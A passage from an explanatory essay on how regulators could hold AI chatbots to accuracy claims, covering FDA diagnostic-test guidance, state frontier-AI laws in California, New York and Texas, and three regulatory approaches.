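The FDA's guidance for diagnostic tests has warned against several of these errors since 2007. It advises developers not to drop unclear results, and not to report the improved figures they get by rechecking only the cases where the new test and the comparison test disagree. If the comparison test isn't good enough to serve as a reference standard, developers should report "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. Many published scores for language models would violate at least one of these recommendations.

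Developers of devices that advise doctors often compare how well doctors do with and without the software. This kind of comparison would have revealed the problem in Bean and colleagues' trial, where chatbots did well alone but members of the public did badly when using them.

All of this depends on knowing the intended use, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have. The FDA infers intended use mainly from how a company labels and promotes its product, so the agency usually won't review a chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. Federal law also exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves.

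A developer who wants approval for a generative system has to choose a task narrow enough to test. "Drafts a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to check" specifies the patients, the input and the user, which "answers medical questions" does not. A system that drafts reports is still harder to test than a yes/no detector, because a report can be wrong in many ways. The FDA asked its outside advisers in November 2024 how to evaluate devices built on generative AI, and consulted them again a year later about such devices for mental health.

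Updates create another difficulty because a study of a locked version provides little evidence about its replacement. The FDA can now approve a plan for future changes. The developer specifies what it may change and how it will test each change, and needn't apply again if it keeps to the plan. This approach suits a tool with one task and a fixed test set better than a chatbot whose behaviour may shift on thousands of subjects at once.

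### American laws on frontier AI

The new state laws on the most advanced AI models focus on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. When they release a new model, they must also describe its intended uses and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires developers to publish an accuracy, hallucination or calibration figure.

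SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a misleading "91% accurate" claim would still fall under ordinary consumer-protection law, as in the Workado and Pieces cases.

Texas has gone slightly further. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, the attorney general can demand, after a complaint, that a company disclose the metrics it uses to evaluate its system and the system's known limitations. The company doesn't have to publish this information or to have measured anything in particular.

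Federal proposals have mostly had the same focus as SB 53. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. It wouldn't require a figure for everyday reliability.

### Three ways to regulate accuracy

Punishing unsupported claims takes the least work of the three approaches. A regulator doesn't have to choose a metric for every product, and a company needs evidence only for the claims it makes. But the penalty comes late. Workado's 98% claim had been off its website for about 14 months when the FTC's order became final. Companies can also avoid trouble by making no measurable claim, which leaves users with less information than before.

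This approach works best when the claim names a specific use. The invented assistant's "91% accurate" claim is well supported in a general advertisement, so someone who asks the assistant only about tax and gets far worse results has no obvious grounds for complaint.

Mandatory metrics also cover companies that would rather not publish figures, and buyers can see the results before they choose. The EU's approach could work well for a product with one purpose once the standards exist. For a chatbot, however, someone must decide which questions to test, and companies can game the result if they choose the questions themselves or if a regulator publishes them. Requiring companies to report results by topic, along with each topic's share of real use, would at least be more informative than one average.

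It would also have to leave some topics out. EFF's objection is strong where people disagree about the right answer, because a government that scored chatbots on abortion or immigration policy would be grading opinions. Drug doses, filing deadlines and benefit rules would be better topics to start with, because they have reference standards that most people accept and mistakes about them can do serious harm.

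Approval for a stated use produces the best evidence, because an outside body examines that evidence before anyone relies on the product. The delay and expense are worthwhile for software that reads cancer scans. A general assistant, however, would need roughly one study for each approved use, and people would still ask it about things no study had covered. A company can also avoid the process by stating that its chatbot isn't for medical use, though this changes the company's legal position much more than its users' behaviour.

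The EU's high-risk rules and the FDA's review both depend on what a company intends its product to do. For general-purpose AI, it would make more sense to base duties on how people use it. A developer whose assistant answers a million health questions a month could have to test it on a random sample of them and publish the results, even if its terms of use rule out medical advice. But a company could avoid this duty by not sorting its conversations by topic, so the law would also have to require companies to count how many conversations fall under each topic.
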